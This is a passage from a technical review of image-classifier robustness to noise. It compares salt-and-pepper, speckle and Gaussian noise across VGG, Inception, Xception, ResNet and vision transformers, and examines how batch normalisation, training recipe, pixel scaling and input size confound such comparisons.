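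Lohn altered 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images in ten ways, at ten strengths each. The alterations were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise (Gaussian, speckle and salt-and-pepper), darkening, brightening, one large blocked-out square and many small ones. Five networks with their original weights then classified the altered images: VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception v3, Xception and ResNet-50.

Most of the scales ran from changes a person would just notice to damage a person would find heavy but not crippling. Lohn judged speckle and salt-and-pepper noise to be harder for the networks than for people, and so stopped those two scales at a milder level. The experiment could not confirm this judgement because it tested no people. Lohn says that comparing the networks with people would take a large human evaluation.

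The claim is also about the gap between networks and people. A noise type that causes many network errors is not especially hard for networks if people make just as many errors on it.

### How strong Lohn's noises were

Lohn's maximum settings were a standard deviation of 150 grey levels for Gaussian noise, σ = 1 for speckle and p = 0.3 for salt-and-pepper. One way to compare them is by the root-mean-square change to a pixel, which is the square root of the average squared change. Before clipping, this equals σ for Gaussian noise at any brightness and σx for speckle at brightness x.

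Salt-and-pepper noise changes a pixel by x when it turns black and by 1 − x when it turns white, each with probability p/2. Therefore

mean squared change = (p/2) · (x² + (1 − x)²).

For a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) and p = 0.3, this is 0.15 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.075. The square root is 0.274, or about 70 of the 255 grey levels.

| Noise | Lohn's maximum | Change to a mid-grey pixel, before clipping | Change across all brightnesses, after clipping |
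|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper | p = 0.3 | 70 | 81 |
| Speckle | σ = 1 | 128 | 87 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.59 (150 levels) | 150 | 96 |

For a mid-grey pixel, the strongest salt-and-pepper noise was less than half as strong as the strongest Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise could not have matched it at any setting, because even at p = 1 it changes a mid-grey pixel by only 128 levels. The end points of Lohn's curves therefore do not show which noise is harder.

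The last column assumes that pixel values are spread evenly from black to white and that the software clips noisy values to that range. Clipping limits the Gaussian and speckle changes but doesn't affect salt-and-pepper noise, so the three figures move closer together. It also makes the noise types more alike. At Lohn's maximum, Gaussian noise pushes about 40% of mid-grey values to pure black or white, more than the 30% of pixels that the strongest salt-and-pepper noise replaces.

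The shapes of the curves are not comparable either, because the root-mean-square change grows in proportion to σ for Gaussian noise before clipping, but with the square root of p for salt-and-pepper noise. At half the maximum setting, the change to a mid-grey pixel is 50% of its maximum for Gaussian noise and 71% for salt-and-pepper noise. A salt-and-pepper curve can therefore drop early and then flatten because of this scaling alone.

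### The ranking in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich list the error of their baseline model, AlexNet, on each corruption, averaged over the five severities. Impulse noise has the highest error of all 19 corruptions, which include blur, snow and fog, and speckle noise has the sixth highest.

| Noise | AlexNet's mean error | Severity 5: mid-grey, before clipping | Severity 5: all brightnesses, after clipping |
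|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 92.3% | 66 | 77 |
| Shot | 89.4% | 104 | 81 |
| Gaussian | 88.6% | 97 | 75 |
| Speckle | 84.5% | 77 | 67 |

The last two columns are root-mean-square changes in grey levels, calculated from the settings in YAMLE.

Impulse noise also causes the most errors in the other six networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich list. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's mean errors gives error rates of about 77% for impulse, 73% for shot and 71% for Gaussian noise.

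Impulse noise causes the most errors of the four types, but across all brightnesses it is only about as strong as Gaussian and shot noise. It can seem unusually harmful for its size if the types are compared at a mid-grey pixel, where it makes the smallest change, because it moves dark and bright pixels further than grey ones. Across all brightnesses, speckle makes the smallest change, which may be why it causes the fewest errors.

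Structural similarity gives yet another picture. The severity 5 settings in ImageNet-C for Gaussian, speckle and impulse noise are 4.2, 2.6 and 5.4 times the strengths that Akbiyik found to be equal by that index. Measured this way, impulse noise is the strongest and speckle the weakest, so AlexNet's errors simply follow the strength of the noise. (The comparison is rough, because impulse noise strikes each colour channel separately and the index does not fall in proportion to the setting.)

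*ConwayNet* (2026), which describes a network design inspired by the Game of Life, extends these severity scales to σ = 1.20 for Gaussian noise and p = 0.90 for impulse noise. At σ = 1.20, clipping turns about two-thirds of mid-grey values pure black or white, which makes the Gaussian noise much like impulse noise.

### Two tests that disagree

Yim and Sohn (2017), in *Enhancing the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks on Quality Degraded Datasets*, got a different order. They tested Inception v3 on 50 ImageNet classes and chose the noise levels by hand. These are its accuracies at the first three levels, without any treatment of the noise:

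| Noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 64.7% | 48.2% | 35.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 71.0% | 54.9% | 40.5% |
| Speckle | 66.7% | 57.5% | 51.4% |

Gaussian noise was the hardest at every level. At level 4, it was harder than salt-and-pepper noise by 27.6% to 30.4%. A slightly higher salt-and-pepper density at each level could have reversed that order.

The most dramatic result for salt-and-pepper noise comes from *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), which introduces a way to visualise how a network's internal activations group images by class. The paper tests ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

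| Network | No noise | Uniform | Gaussian | Speckle | Shot | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.0% | 93.0% | 91.5% | 94.5% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 76.0% | 63.0% | 59.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With ten equally common classes, random guessing would give 10.0% accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy fell just as far under shot noise as under salt-and-pepper noise. For the transformer, salt-and-pepper was clearly the most harmful of the five noise types. In the transformer's last layers, most classes still formed separate groups under Gaussian noise, but many overlapped under salt-and-pepper noise.

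Athreya and Rosen call the transformer's loss disproportionate because the noise altered only 10% of the pixels, but those pixels changed a great deal. With p = 0.10, the root-mean-square change to a mid-grey pixel is 40 grey levels, compared with 26 for their Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1). Setting p = 0.04 would have matched the two at mid-grey. The ImageNet-C settings for pictures this small, as YAMLE lists them, reach σ = 0.10 for Gaussian noise but only p = 0.07 for impulse noise.

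Salt-and-pepper noise was thus about 1.6 times as strong as Gaussian noise in this test. That difference probably does not explain why the transformer lost 34 points of accuracy to salt-and-pepper noise and 4.5 to Gaussian noise. But accuracy can fall steeply once noise passes a certain level, so measuring how much of the gap remains would require a test at matched strengths.

### Three ways to equate severity

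**Equal pixel change.** An experimenter can adjust the settings until every noise type produces the same root-mean-square change. This needs no human participants and takes one line of code. But a few large changes and many small ones can produce the same root-mean-square value, although they may look very different to a person and affect a network's filters differently. The result also depends on image brightness and clipping, as the ImageNet-C settings show. This method is useful for the engineering question of which kind of disturbance does the most harm for its size.

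The experimenter can instead match the noises by human accuracy, setting each to the level at which people score, say, 75%, and test the networks at those levels. If a network then scores 60% on one noise and 20% on the other, the second is harder for the network relative to people. Testing Lohn's claim requires this comparison.

For *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran an online version of the Tübingen experiments with 7,718 people, and their data make such matching possible for some types of noise. They measured the strength of each distortion using visual information fidelity, an estimate of how much of the original picture's visual information survives. A strength of 0 means all of it survives, and 1 means none does.

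When they plotted human accuracy against this strength, the curves for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise did not differ significantly. An experimenter could therefore match these four by the formula and expect them to be about equally hard for people. (A small difference could still have escaped detection.)

The networks' accuracy was similar under Gaussian and uniform noise up to a strength of 0.8, but beyond that it was higher under uniform noise. So two noises that are equally hard for people, and that differ only in the distribution of their random values, can affect a network differently.

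By the same measure, ImageNet-C has gaps in its range of noise strengths. Shen and colleagues divided the range into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. The benchmark covered 44% of the bins for Gaussian noise and 39% for impulse noise, with almost no Gaussian images below a strength of 0.5. A ranking based on ImageNet-C therefore mostly reflects how classifiers handle heavy noise.

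The experimenter can also compare noise types at settings that occur equally often in practice, or weight each result by how often the noise occurs. Suppose one noise lowers a network's accuracy by 80 points but affects one picture in 10,000, while another lowers it by 5 points and affects one picture in ten. Averaged over all pictures, the loss is 0.008 points for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the milder noise matters far more to the user.

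Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions as they occur in the world, but their benchmark weights all 15 corruptions and all five severities equally. Lohn considers a distortion's real-world likelihood a more important baseline than human performance. Ranking noise types by likelihood would put heavy salt-and-pepper noise near the bottom for ordinary cameras, since a working camera does not lose a tenth of its pixels. Speckle would also rank low for photographs, but high for radar and ultrasound.

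### The evidence on salt-and-pepper noise

The closest available comparison at equal human accuracy combines two of the earlier experiments. People were more accurate under salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 (84%) than under uniform noise of width 0.1 (75%), yet VGG-19 scored only 15% under the salt-and-pepper noise, while the very similar VGG-16 scored 44% under the uniform noise.

The match is imperfect because the photographs in the salt-and-pepper experiment were easier for people. People's accuracy fell further from its level on clean photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, so that noise may have been the stronger of the two. This would explain some of the difference between 44% and 15%. Still, the difference is in the direction Lohn's claim predicts.

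Lohn's test with blocked-out squares adds indirect support. All five networks lost more accuracy to many small squares than to a single large one that hid about the same share of the picture. Salt-and-pepper noise is the extreme case of this scattering, with each hidden patch a single pixel. Matching the hidden area makes this comparison fairer than the one between Lohn's noise types, but it leaves open whether people would show the same pattern.

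Together with the transformer's large loss in Athreya and Rosen's test, this makes it likely that salt-and-pepper noise is harder than Gaussian or uniform noise for many networks trained on clean pictures, even after allowing for noise strength. The effect varies among convolutional networks. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, ResNeXt and BiT-M performed far better than VGG-19 at p = 0.1.

### The evidence on speckle noise

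Speckle is not the hardest noise in any of these rankings. It has the lowest error of the four noise types in ImageNet-C, and it is the easiest of three at levels 2 and 3 in Yim and Sohn's test. The vision transformer lost only 1.5 points under speckle.

The noise types rank in the same order when the noise is very light. In ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark to ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich repeatedly add slight noise to a picture and count how often the network's label differs from its label for the clean picture. AlexNet's label changed in 30.1% of cases under shot noise, 23.7% under Gaussian noise and 18.7% under speckle.

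All of these results depend on how much speckle the experimenters used, and speckle could rank as harder if the noise levels were matched more fairly. ResNet-50's scores in Athreya and Rosen's test, 59% under speckle and 63% under Gaussian noise, hint at this. The two scores are effectively equal, because with 200 test pictures each has a margin of error of about 7 points. Athreya and Rosen give σ = 0.1 for Gaussian noise but no value for speckle. If they used 0.1 for both, speckle changed a mid-grey pixel only half as much as Gaussian noise but did about the same damage to ResNet-50. The transformer, however, would then show no sign of special difficulty with speckle, since weaker noise should lower its score less.

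Shen and colleagues did not include speckle either, which is the larger gap. Speckle therefore still has no human baseline, and Lohn's claim about it remains untested. To test the claim, researchers would have to show people speckled photographs at several values of σ, find the value at which people are as accurate as they are under a given level of Gaussian noise, and run the networks at those two settings.

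## Comparisons of VGG, Inception and Xception under noise

Lohn's experiment is also the source of a claim that Inception and Xception withstand noise better than VGG. The three designs arrange their filters differently, but they also differ in training, normalisation and input image size, any of which could change how noise affects a network.

### Three ways to arrange filters

VGG is named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, which introduced it in 2014. Nearly all its layers use 3-by-3 filters. Two such layers in a row cover a 5-by-5 patch of the image, and three cover a 7-by-7 patch. If every layer has C input and C output channels (a channel is one map of filter outputs), three 3-by-3 layers have 27C² weights, while a single 7-by-7 layer has 49C². Max pooling halves the width and height of the maps between groups of layers.

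An Inception module runs filters of several sizes, such as 1-by-1, 3-by-3 and 5-by-5, in parallel on the same input and stacks their outputs, so the next module receives both fine and coarse information. Inception v3, a later version of GoogLeNet, replaces the larger filters with sequences of smaller ones.

Xception, short for "extreme Inception", replaces ordinary convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels and different channels at once, with depthwise separable convolutions. These first run one small filter over each channel by itself, then mix the channels with 1-by-1 filters. With 256 channels in and out, an ordinary 3-by-3 layer has 589,824 weights and a separable one has 67,840. Xception has 36 convolutional layers in 14 modules, and most modules have a shortcut connection that adds the module's input to its output.

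Only experiments can show which of the three networks resists noise best, because these arrangements do not settle it. A filter that averages a 7-by-7 patch reduces independent noise by a factor of 7. Three successive 3-by-3 averages reduce it by a factor of 5.2, because the central pixels count more heavily than the outer ones. But most trained filters detect edges and patterns rather than simply averaging, and rectification between the layers makes the overall effect harder to calculate. Shortcut connections also carry noise forward along with the image.

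### What Lohn wrote

Lohn wrote that "Inception and Xception are comparably stable against noise" directly after remarking that VGG-16 and VGG-19 are comparably stable when pictures become brighter or darker. The sentence most naturally means that Inception and Xception behave like each other under noise. Lohn does not write that either of them outperforms VGG.

Lohn published the accuracies only as curves and doesn't say how large any gap is between VGG and the other two. Each point on a curve comes from 1,000 pictures, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a small gap would mean little. Lohn also reports that Inception did poorly on brightened and darkened pictures while Xception behaved more like ResNet-50, which is a reason not to expect related designs to behave alike.

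### Tests on birds, vehicles, brain scans and streets

The clearest result in VGG's favour comes from *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016), in which Rodner, Simon and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19 to tell 200 North American bird species apart in photographs. Among other distortions, they tested pepper noise, which sets values to 0 but never to full brightness. They applied it to each colour channel separately, so a density of 4% altered about 11.5% of the pixels. At that density, VGG-19 lost about 10 points of accuracy, while GoogLeNet and AlexNet each lost about 20. VGG-19's lead over GoogLeNet therefore grew from 3.5 points on clean images (81.3% against 77.8%) to more than 13.

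This comparison is fairer than most because VGG-19 and GoogLeNet take inputs of the same size and neither original design uses batch normalisation. In the Tübingen test with uniform noise, VGG-16 also ended with higher accuracy than GoogLeNet, though accuracy fell by nearly the same number of percentage points for both.

Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*, tested VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and MobileNet, a small network for phones. They gave each network new final layers and trained it on two sets of clean images, one of everyday objects in eight classes and one of digits over photographic backgrounds. They then added Gaussian noise with σ from 0 to 1, using either the same noise in every colour channel or independent noise in each. The two VGG networks lost accuracy most slowly in both cases. They also tested salt-and-pepper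 noise, but did not say which of the five networks handled it best. Like Lohn, they plotted the results as curves without listing the values.

Depth is a suspected cause of the sensitivity to noise, because VGG has fewer layers than the other designs. Part of the evidence is a sixth network, CapsuleNet, which has only six layers and resisted noise best. Replacing its first layers with the convolutional layers of VGG-19 made it more accurate on clean images but more sensitive to noise.

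Results on ImageNet-C count against depth as a general explanation for fragility under noise, since the deeper VGG and ResNet models tested are no more fragile than the shallower ones. For Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich report a corruption error of 97 for VGG-11 and 89 for VGG-19, and 87 for ResNet-18 and 80 for ResNet-50. The average accuracy loss is about 55 points for VGG-11, 51 for VGG-19 and 47 for both ResNets.

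In *An Experimental Study for Evaluating the Performance of CNN Pre-Trained Models*, Bakır and Eker (2024) found a different ranking, with a difference in performance between Inception and Xception. They trained six networks on clean pictures of fighter aircraft, cars and tanks, then tested them with three amounts of Gaussian noise, labelled 25%, 50% and 75%. Based on the signal-to-noise ratios they list, the noise typically changed a pixel by about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the range of severities 2 to 4 in ImageNet-C.

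| Network | No noise | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.00% | 95.99% | 92.33% | 73.33% |
| GoogLeNet | 98.00% | 97.33% | 88.33% | 68.99% |
| VGG-19 | 98.33% | 97.11% | 81.68% | 26.41% |
| MobileNet | 98.66% | 86.33% | 42.66% | 35.33% |
| Xception | 97.33% | 89.77% | 25.49% | 14.13% |

The low accuracy figures may be F1 scores entered in the wrong column. An accuracy of 14.13% is impossible on a test set of 300 pictures, because it would mean 42.4 correct answers. Bakır and Eker also report that Xception and VGG-19 classified almost every picture as a car at the highest noise level. With three equally common classes, this would give an accuracy of about 33% but an average F1 score of about 17%. (F1 combines the share of a class that a network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right.) Even so, Xception failed at a noise level where GoogLeNet and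 VGG-19 still recognised most of the pictures.

Inception did badly on noisy brain scans. In *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fiorentinos added Gaussian noise with σ = 1.0 to magnetic resonance images of tumours and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the output of each layer. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in the last layers of VGG-16, VGG-19 and Xception, but in Inception v3 they stayed well below their accuracy without the added noise. A probe measures how much usable information a layer holds, so these results don't show how accurately the whole networks would label the images. Fiorentinos attributes the passage of noise through ResNet-50 to its shortcut connections, but Xception also did well with shortcut connections.

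The best evidence for Xception comes from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) trained one segmentation system, DeepLabv3+, with six different backbones, the networks that extract features. They trained on clean street scenes and tested with noise at ImageNet-C severities 1 to 3. They also tested other systems, including FCN8s and DilatedNet, which are based on VGG-16. Each score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes and given as a percentage.

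| Network | System | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception-41 | DeepLabv3+ | 77.8 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 43.7 |
| Xception-71 | DeepLabv3+ | 78.6 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3+ | 77.1 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 36.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3+ | 76.6 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 31.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | DeepLabv3+ | 72.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| VGG-16 | DilatedNet | 68.6 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
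| VGG-16 | FCN8s | 66.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 24.9 |

Within DeepLabv3+, Xception-41 beats both ResNets on every noise type, with nearly the same clean score. This is good evidence that Xception handles noise better than ResNet, but it doesn't show how Xception compares with VGG, because no VGG network ran inside DeepLabv3+. The two VGG-16 systems also differ by 9 points on Gaussian noise, and the better one nearly matches Xception-41 despite a much lower clean score.

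Separable convolutions do not seem to explain Xception's success either. MobileNet-V2 also has them, along with shortcuts and batch normalisation, but it scores lowest of the five backbones in the table on all three noise types.

| Comparison | Task | Noise | Result | Better under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Gaussian, speckle, salt-and-pepper | Inception v3 and Xception similar to each other | No stated comparison with VGG |
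| Geirhos and colleagues (2017) | 16 everyday categories | Uniform, width 0.1 | VGG-16 44%, GoogLeNet 34% | VGG |
| Rodner and colleagues | 200 bird species | Pepper, 4% | VGG-19 loses 10 points, GoogLeNet 20 | VGG |
| Roy and colleagues | 8 object classes; digits | Gaussian | VGG declines more slowly than Inception v3 | VGG |
| Bakır and Eker | 3 vehicle classes | Gaussian, "50%" | GoogLeNet 88%, VGG-19 82%, Xception 25% | GoogLeNet; Xception worst |
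| Fiorentinos | Brain tumour scans | Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | Late layers near perfect in VGG and Xception, worse in Inception v3 | VGG and Xception |
| Kamann and Rother | Street scenes, pixel by pixel | Gaussian, impulse, speckle | Xception-41 above both VGG-16 systems | Xception, but the systems differ |

VGG beats an Inception network in four of these tests and loses in one. Xception is far behind VGG on vehicles, level with it on brain scans and ahead of it on street scenes. The claim that Inception and Xception generally withstand noise better than VGG therefore has little support, and for Inception the evidence leans the other way. But the tests disagree too much to safely conclude the reverse.

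### Batch normalisation

The results disagree partly because researchers compare whole networks rather than individual design features. For example, the original VGG networks have no batch normalisation, while Inception v3 and Xception use it throughout. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested VGG-19 with and without it.

| Measure | VGG-19 | VGG-19 with batch normalisation | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
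| Clean error | 27.6% | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Corruption error, Gaussian | 89 | 82 | 80 |
| Corruption error, shot | 91 | 83 | 82 |
| Corruption error, impulse | 95 | 88 | 83 |
| Relative corruption error, Gaussian | 114 | 104 | 104 |

The two Gaussian noise scores for VGG-19 correspond to average errors of about 79% without batch normalisation and 73% with it. Batch normalisation therefore lowers the error by about 6 points under Gaussian noise, but by less than 2 on clean pictures. It closes most of the gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for Gaussian and shot noise, and a little over half of it for impulse noise. VGG-19 also does better with batch normalisation under the very light Gaussian noise of ImageNet-P, where its label changes 67% as often as AlexNet's, compared with 75% without it.

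It is surprising that batch normalisation helps VGG-19 under noise, because noise shifts activations away from the statistics that these layers keep fixed after training. The benefits evidently outweigh that harm. Batch normalisation also makes training more stable, so the two versions may have reached quite different weights, which may partly explain the gain. Either way, when plain VGG is compared with Inception v3 or Xception, its lack of batch normalisation puts it at a disadvantage unrelated to how the filters are arranged.

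### Training and clean accuracy

A network's training can matter more than its design. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. These included several versions of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, that all take 224 by 224 pixel inputs but were trained differently.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
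|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, with a method (SAM) that favours weights whose small changes do little harm | 80.24% | 57.13% |
| Original recipe, larger image collection first | 81.79% | 60.91% |
| ImageNet only, strong image alterations and regularisation | 79.15% | 62.21% |
| Strong alterations and regularisation, larger collection first | 84.53% | 71.19% |
| Revised version of the same recipe | 85.10% | 74.50% |

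The scores under noise span 17 points, although every row uses the same architecture. Accuracy on clean images spans only 6 points and does not predict the ranking under noise. The network with the lowest clean accuracy ranks third under noise, ahead of two others.

Lohn tested VGG, Inception v3 and Xception with their standard weights, which came from different training recipes. A difference between two of Lohn's curves could therefore come from the recipes as easily as from the filters.

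### Pixel scaling

Networks differ in how pixel values are scaled before an image enters them. In the Keras library, VGG's inputs span a range of 255, with an average colour subtracted, while inputs to Inception v3 and Xception range from −1 to 1.

Kim and colleagues argue that how a model scales pixel values affects its robustness. Many ordinary vision transformers divide pixel values by 0.5, while CLIP divides them by about 0.26, so the same noise is up to 1.91 times as strong when it enters CLIP. They use this to explain why CLIP's transformers withstand noise less well than transformers trained on labelled images.

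The factor of 1.91 is a limit on how much more sensitive a network could be if nothing else changed. Rescaling enlarges the object as much as the noise, and training can compensate by making the first layer's weights smaller. For example, VGG's inputs in Keras span a range about 128 times as wide as Inception's, but this does not mean that VGG is 128 times as sensitive. CLIP also differs from the other transformers in its training images and training task, which could explain some of its weakness.

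Mistakes in scaling do more certain harm. *Understanding and Discussing Weaknesses in Deep Neural Networks* (Schous, 2019) compared VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Xception on small photographs enlarged to fit each network. Each network's score was the average probability it gave to its original label after the noise was added. VGG-16 scored 0.0019, ResNet-50 0.0014 and Xception 0.0013. But a network that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would score 0.001, and raising σ from 0.055 to 0.255 lowered VGG-16's score by less than 1%.

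The scores barely change with the amount of noise, so noise is unlikely to be their cause. A likelier cause is that the scikit-image noise function Schous used returns values between 0 and 1. If Schous passed these values to VGG-16 without scaling them back to the range 0 to 255, the network received almost black images. Schous had earlier dropped Inception from the study because it labelled nearly everything "web site", which also points to a fault in preparing the images. VGG's first place in this study is therefore not evidence of how well it handles noise.

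### Input size

VGG and ResNet-50 normally take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, while Inception v3 and Xception take 299 by 299. The same object therefore covers (299/224)² = 1.78 times as many pixels in the larger input, so averaging independent noise over the whole object reduces it by a further factor of √1.78 = 1.33.

In principle, the larger input alone could let a network tolerate 1.33 times as much noise. This is slightly less than one severity step in ImageNet-C, where σ rises by a factor of about 1.5 per step. A real network would gain less, because its first filters cover the same few pixels at either input size and only the later layers combine evidence from the whole object.

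The advantage depends on adding the noise after resizing. If a large photograph is already noisy, shrinking it averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the noise, and the smaller input benefits more. The table shows this for a photograph 448 pixels wide, noise with σ = 0.18, and an object that would be 100 pixels wide in the smaller input. It assumes that shrinking averages all the pixels within each new one, and it ignores clipping.

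| When the noise enters | Input width | Noise per input pixel | Noise after averaging over the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| After resizing | 224 | 0.18 | 0.0018 |
| After resizing | 299 | 0.18 | 0.00135 |
| Before resizing | 224 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Before resizing | 299 | 0.12 | 0.0009 |

When noise is added before resizing, both networks receive the same information about the object as a whole, because their inputs come from the same original pixels. The larger input no longer has an advantage. It also has 1.33 times as much noise in each pixel, which rectification and max pooling in the first layers can turn into false edges before later layers can average it out. The network with the smaller input may then do better.

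Shrinking an image changes the look of salt-and-pepper noise as well as its strength. If 10% of pixels are altered (p = 0.1) and each new pixel averages four old ones, 34% of the new pixels contain at least one altered value. Most of these contain only one, so their values change by only a quarter as much as the original pixel's did. The noise then looks more like Gaussian grain than scattered black and white dots.

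Enlarging a noisy picture gives no advantage, since interpolation fills the extra pixels with mixtures of the old ones and adds no independent values. The standard ImageNet-C pictures are 224 pixels wide, but Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply an "Inception-sized" edition. Enlarging the standard pictures for Inception is therefore a different test from using that edition.

Kim and colleagues' list includes 12 pairs of vision transformers that differ in input size (384 pixels against 224 or 256) but are otherwise described identically. In all 12 pairs, the model with the larger input was more accurate on clean images but lost more percentage points under noise, and in nine it was less accurate than the smaller-input model on noisy images. For one ViT-B/16, moving from 224 to 384 pixels raised clean accuracy from 81.79% to 84.20% but lowered accuracy under noise from 60.91% to 54.91%. Kim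 and colleagues calculate that shrinking a picture from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy (the squared noise) in each pixel. This explanation applies when the noise is present before resizing.

In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, Swingler found that Inception v3 was more robust than ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 on average over 14 kinds of damage, even though the test used only photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. But Inception v3 had an easier test, because it takes larger pictures and Swingler resized the photographs before applying damage measured in pixels. One kind of damage added black boxes 2 to 5 pixels on a side, with the number of boxes proportional to the picture's width plus its height. Each step covered about 1.1% of a 224-pixel picture but 0.8% of a 299-pixel one, and each box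 hid a smaller part of the object in the larger picture.

Lohn does not specify whether the noise was added before or after resizing. If it was added after, and the networks had their usual input sizes, Inception v3 and Xception shared an advantage over the other three networks. Their curves would then tend to be similar to each other and higher than VGG's, even if the arrangement of filters made no difference.

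### Controlled comparisons

To isolate the effect of filter arrangement, an experimenter would train VGG, Inception and Xception from scratch on the same photographs, with the same data augmentation and equal tuning effort. All three would use batch normalisation, the same pixel scaling and the same input size. The experimenter would add noise after resizing, at several strengths, and report accuracy at each strength and on clean images.

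Each design would also need several training runs from different random starting weights. Kim and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-50 five times on photographs of pets, and its accuracy under noise averaged 38.1% with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. A gap of 10 points between two networks trained once each could therefore be due to chance. On their other four sets of photographs, the standard deviation was 3 points or less for every variant, so the number of runs needed depends on the task.

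None of the comparisons of VGG with Inception or Xception described above meets all these conditions. Kim and colleagues come closer for ResNet-50, because they changed one part at a time. Replacing max pooling with average pooling near the input raised accuracy under Gaussian noise on all five of their image sets, by 0.7 points on birds to 15.8 on aircraft. Larger filters in the first layer also helped. First-layer filter size cannot explain differences between VGG, Inception v3 and Xception, since all three begin with 3-by-3 filters. GoogLeNet begins with 7-by-7 filters but scored lower than VGG-19 on the noisy bird images, so a large first filter does not guarantee better accuracy under noise.

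They extend the advice about large first filters to vision transformers, whose first layer cuts the picture into square patches. Their evidence is weaker here because they judge robustness by how many places a model rises in the ranking of 1,174 models when noise is added, and a model with low clean accuracy has more places to gain. One ViT-B with patches 32 pixels wide rose 506 places, while its counterpart with 16-pixel patches rose 375. But the 16-pixel model was more accurate under noise, 62.21% to 58.44%, and noise lowered the accuracy of both by almost the same number of points. In all seven such pairs in their list, the model with smaller patches was more accurate on noisy pictures.

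Comparing transformers with convolutional networks is difficult for the same reasons as comparing VGG with Inception. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies often found that transformers lose less accuracy under corruption, and the transformer in Athreya and Rosen's test beat ResNet-50 on every noise type. But the models in such tests usually differ in training recipe as well as design, and changing the recipe alone can shift one transformer's score by 17 points.

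Some of the more useful results concern parts that an engineer can add to any of these networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that multigrid networks, which process a picture at several resolutions in every layer, clearly beat ResNets on noise at nearly the same clean accuracy. This lends some support to the idea behind Inception, although Inception's branches vary filter size rather than resolution. Roy and colleagues made all of their convolutional networks more robust by inserting a fixed blurring filter followed by a trainable one. In VGG-19, the change lowered clean accuracy by 6% and improved accuracy under colour Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise by up to 68%.

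## Experiments that train networks on noise

Most of the networks that failed on noisy pictures had been trained on clean photographs, so the lack of noise in their training may explain the failures. Researchers can test this by adding noise to the training images. If a network then classifies images with that noise well, its architecture did not prevent it from doing so. It has learned something more general than one noise pattern if it also handles types of noise that were missing from its training.

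### One distortion at a time

In the second half of their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the ImageNet photographs that belong to their 16 everyday categories, about a fifth of the collection. They trained one network on ordinary colour photographs and eight others on a single kind of altered image each, such as blurred, rotated or noisy pictures. The strength of the alteration varied at random from picture to picture, over the same levels they used for testing. For salt-and-pepper noise, these levels were p = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95.

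Each network trained on a single distortion beat people by a large margin on that distortion, wherever human scores existed. An ordinary convolutional network can therefore learn to recognise objects in heavy noise. When a network trained on clean images fails on noisy ones, that does not mean the noise has destroyed the information it needs.

The skill did not carry over to other noise. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two types of noise look much alike to people.

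Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks for twice as long on every image type except one, either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. These networks did well on the types they were trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the omitted noise, where chance is 6.25% and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. Training on many other distortions therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between chance and the specialised network's score.

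Training on uniform noise and one other distortion did not clearly help either. These networks trained for twice as long and improved on the distortions they trained on, but so did a network that trained on uniform noise alone for the same length of time.

These tests could have missed a modest benefit. Each used a single intermediate noise strength, at which the network trained on ordinary colour photographs was also near chance on both noise types. The tests would not have detected an improvement that appears only in lighter noise.

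### Fine-tuning on Gaussian and speckle noise

Two years later, another Tübingen group found much broader benefits. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, took a ResNet-50 that had already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and continued its training with noise. The training looks for the weights that minimise

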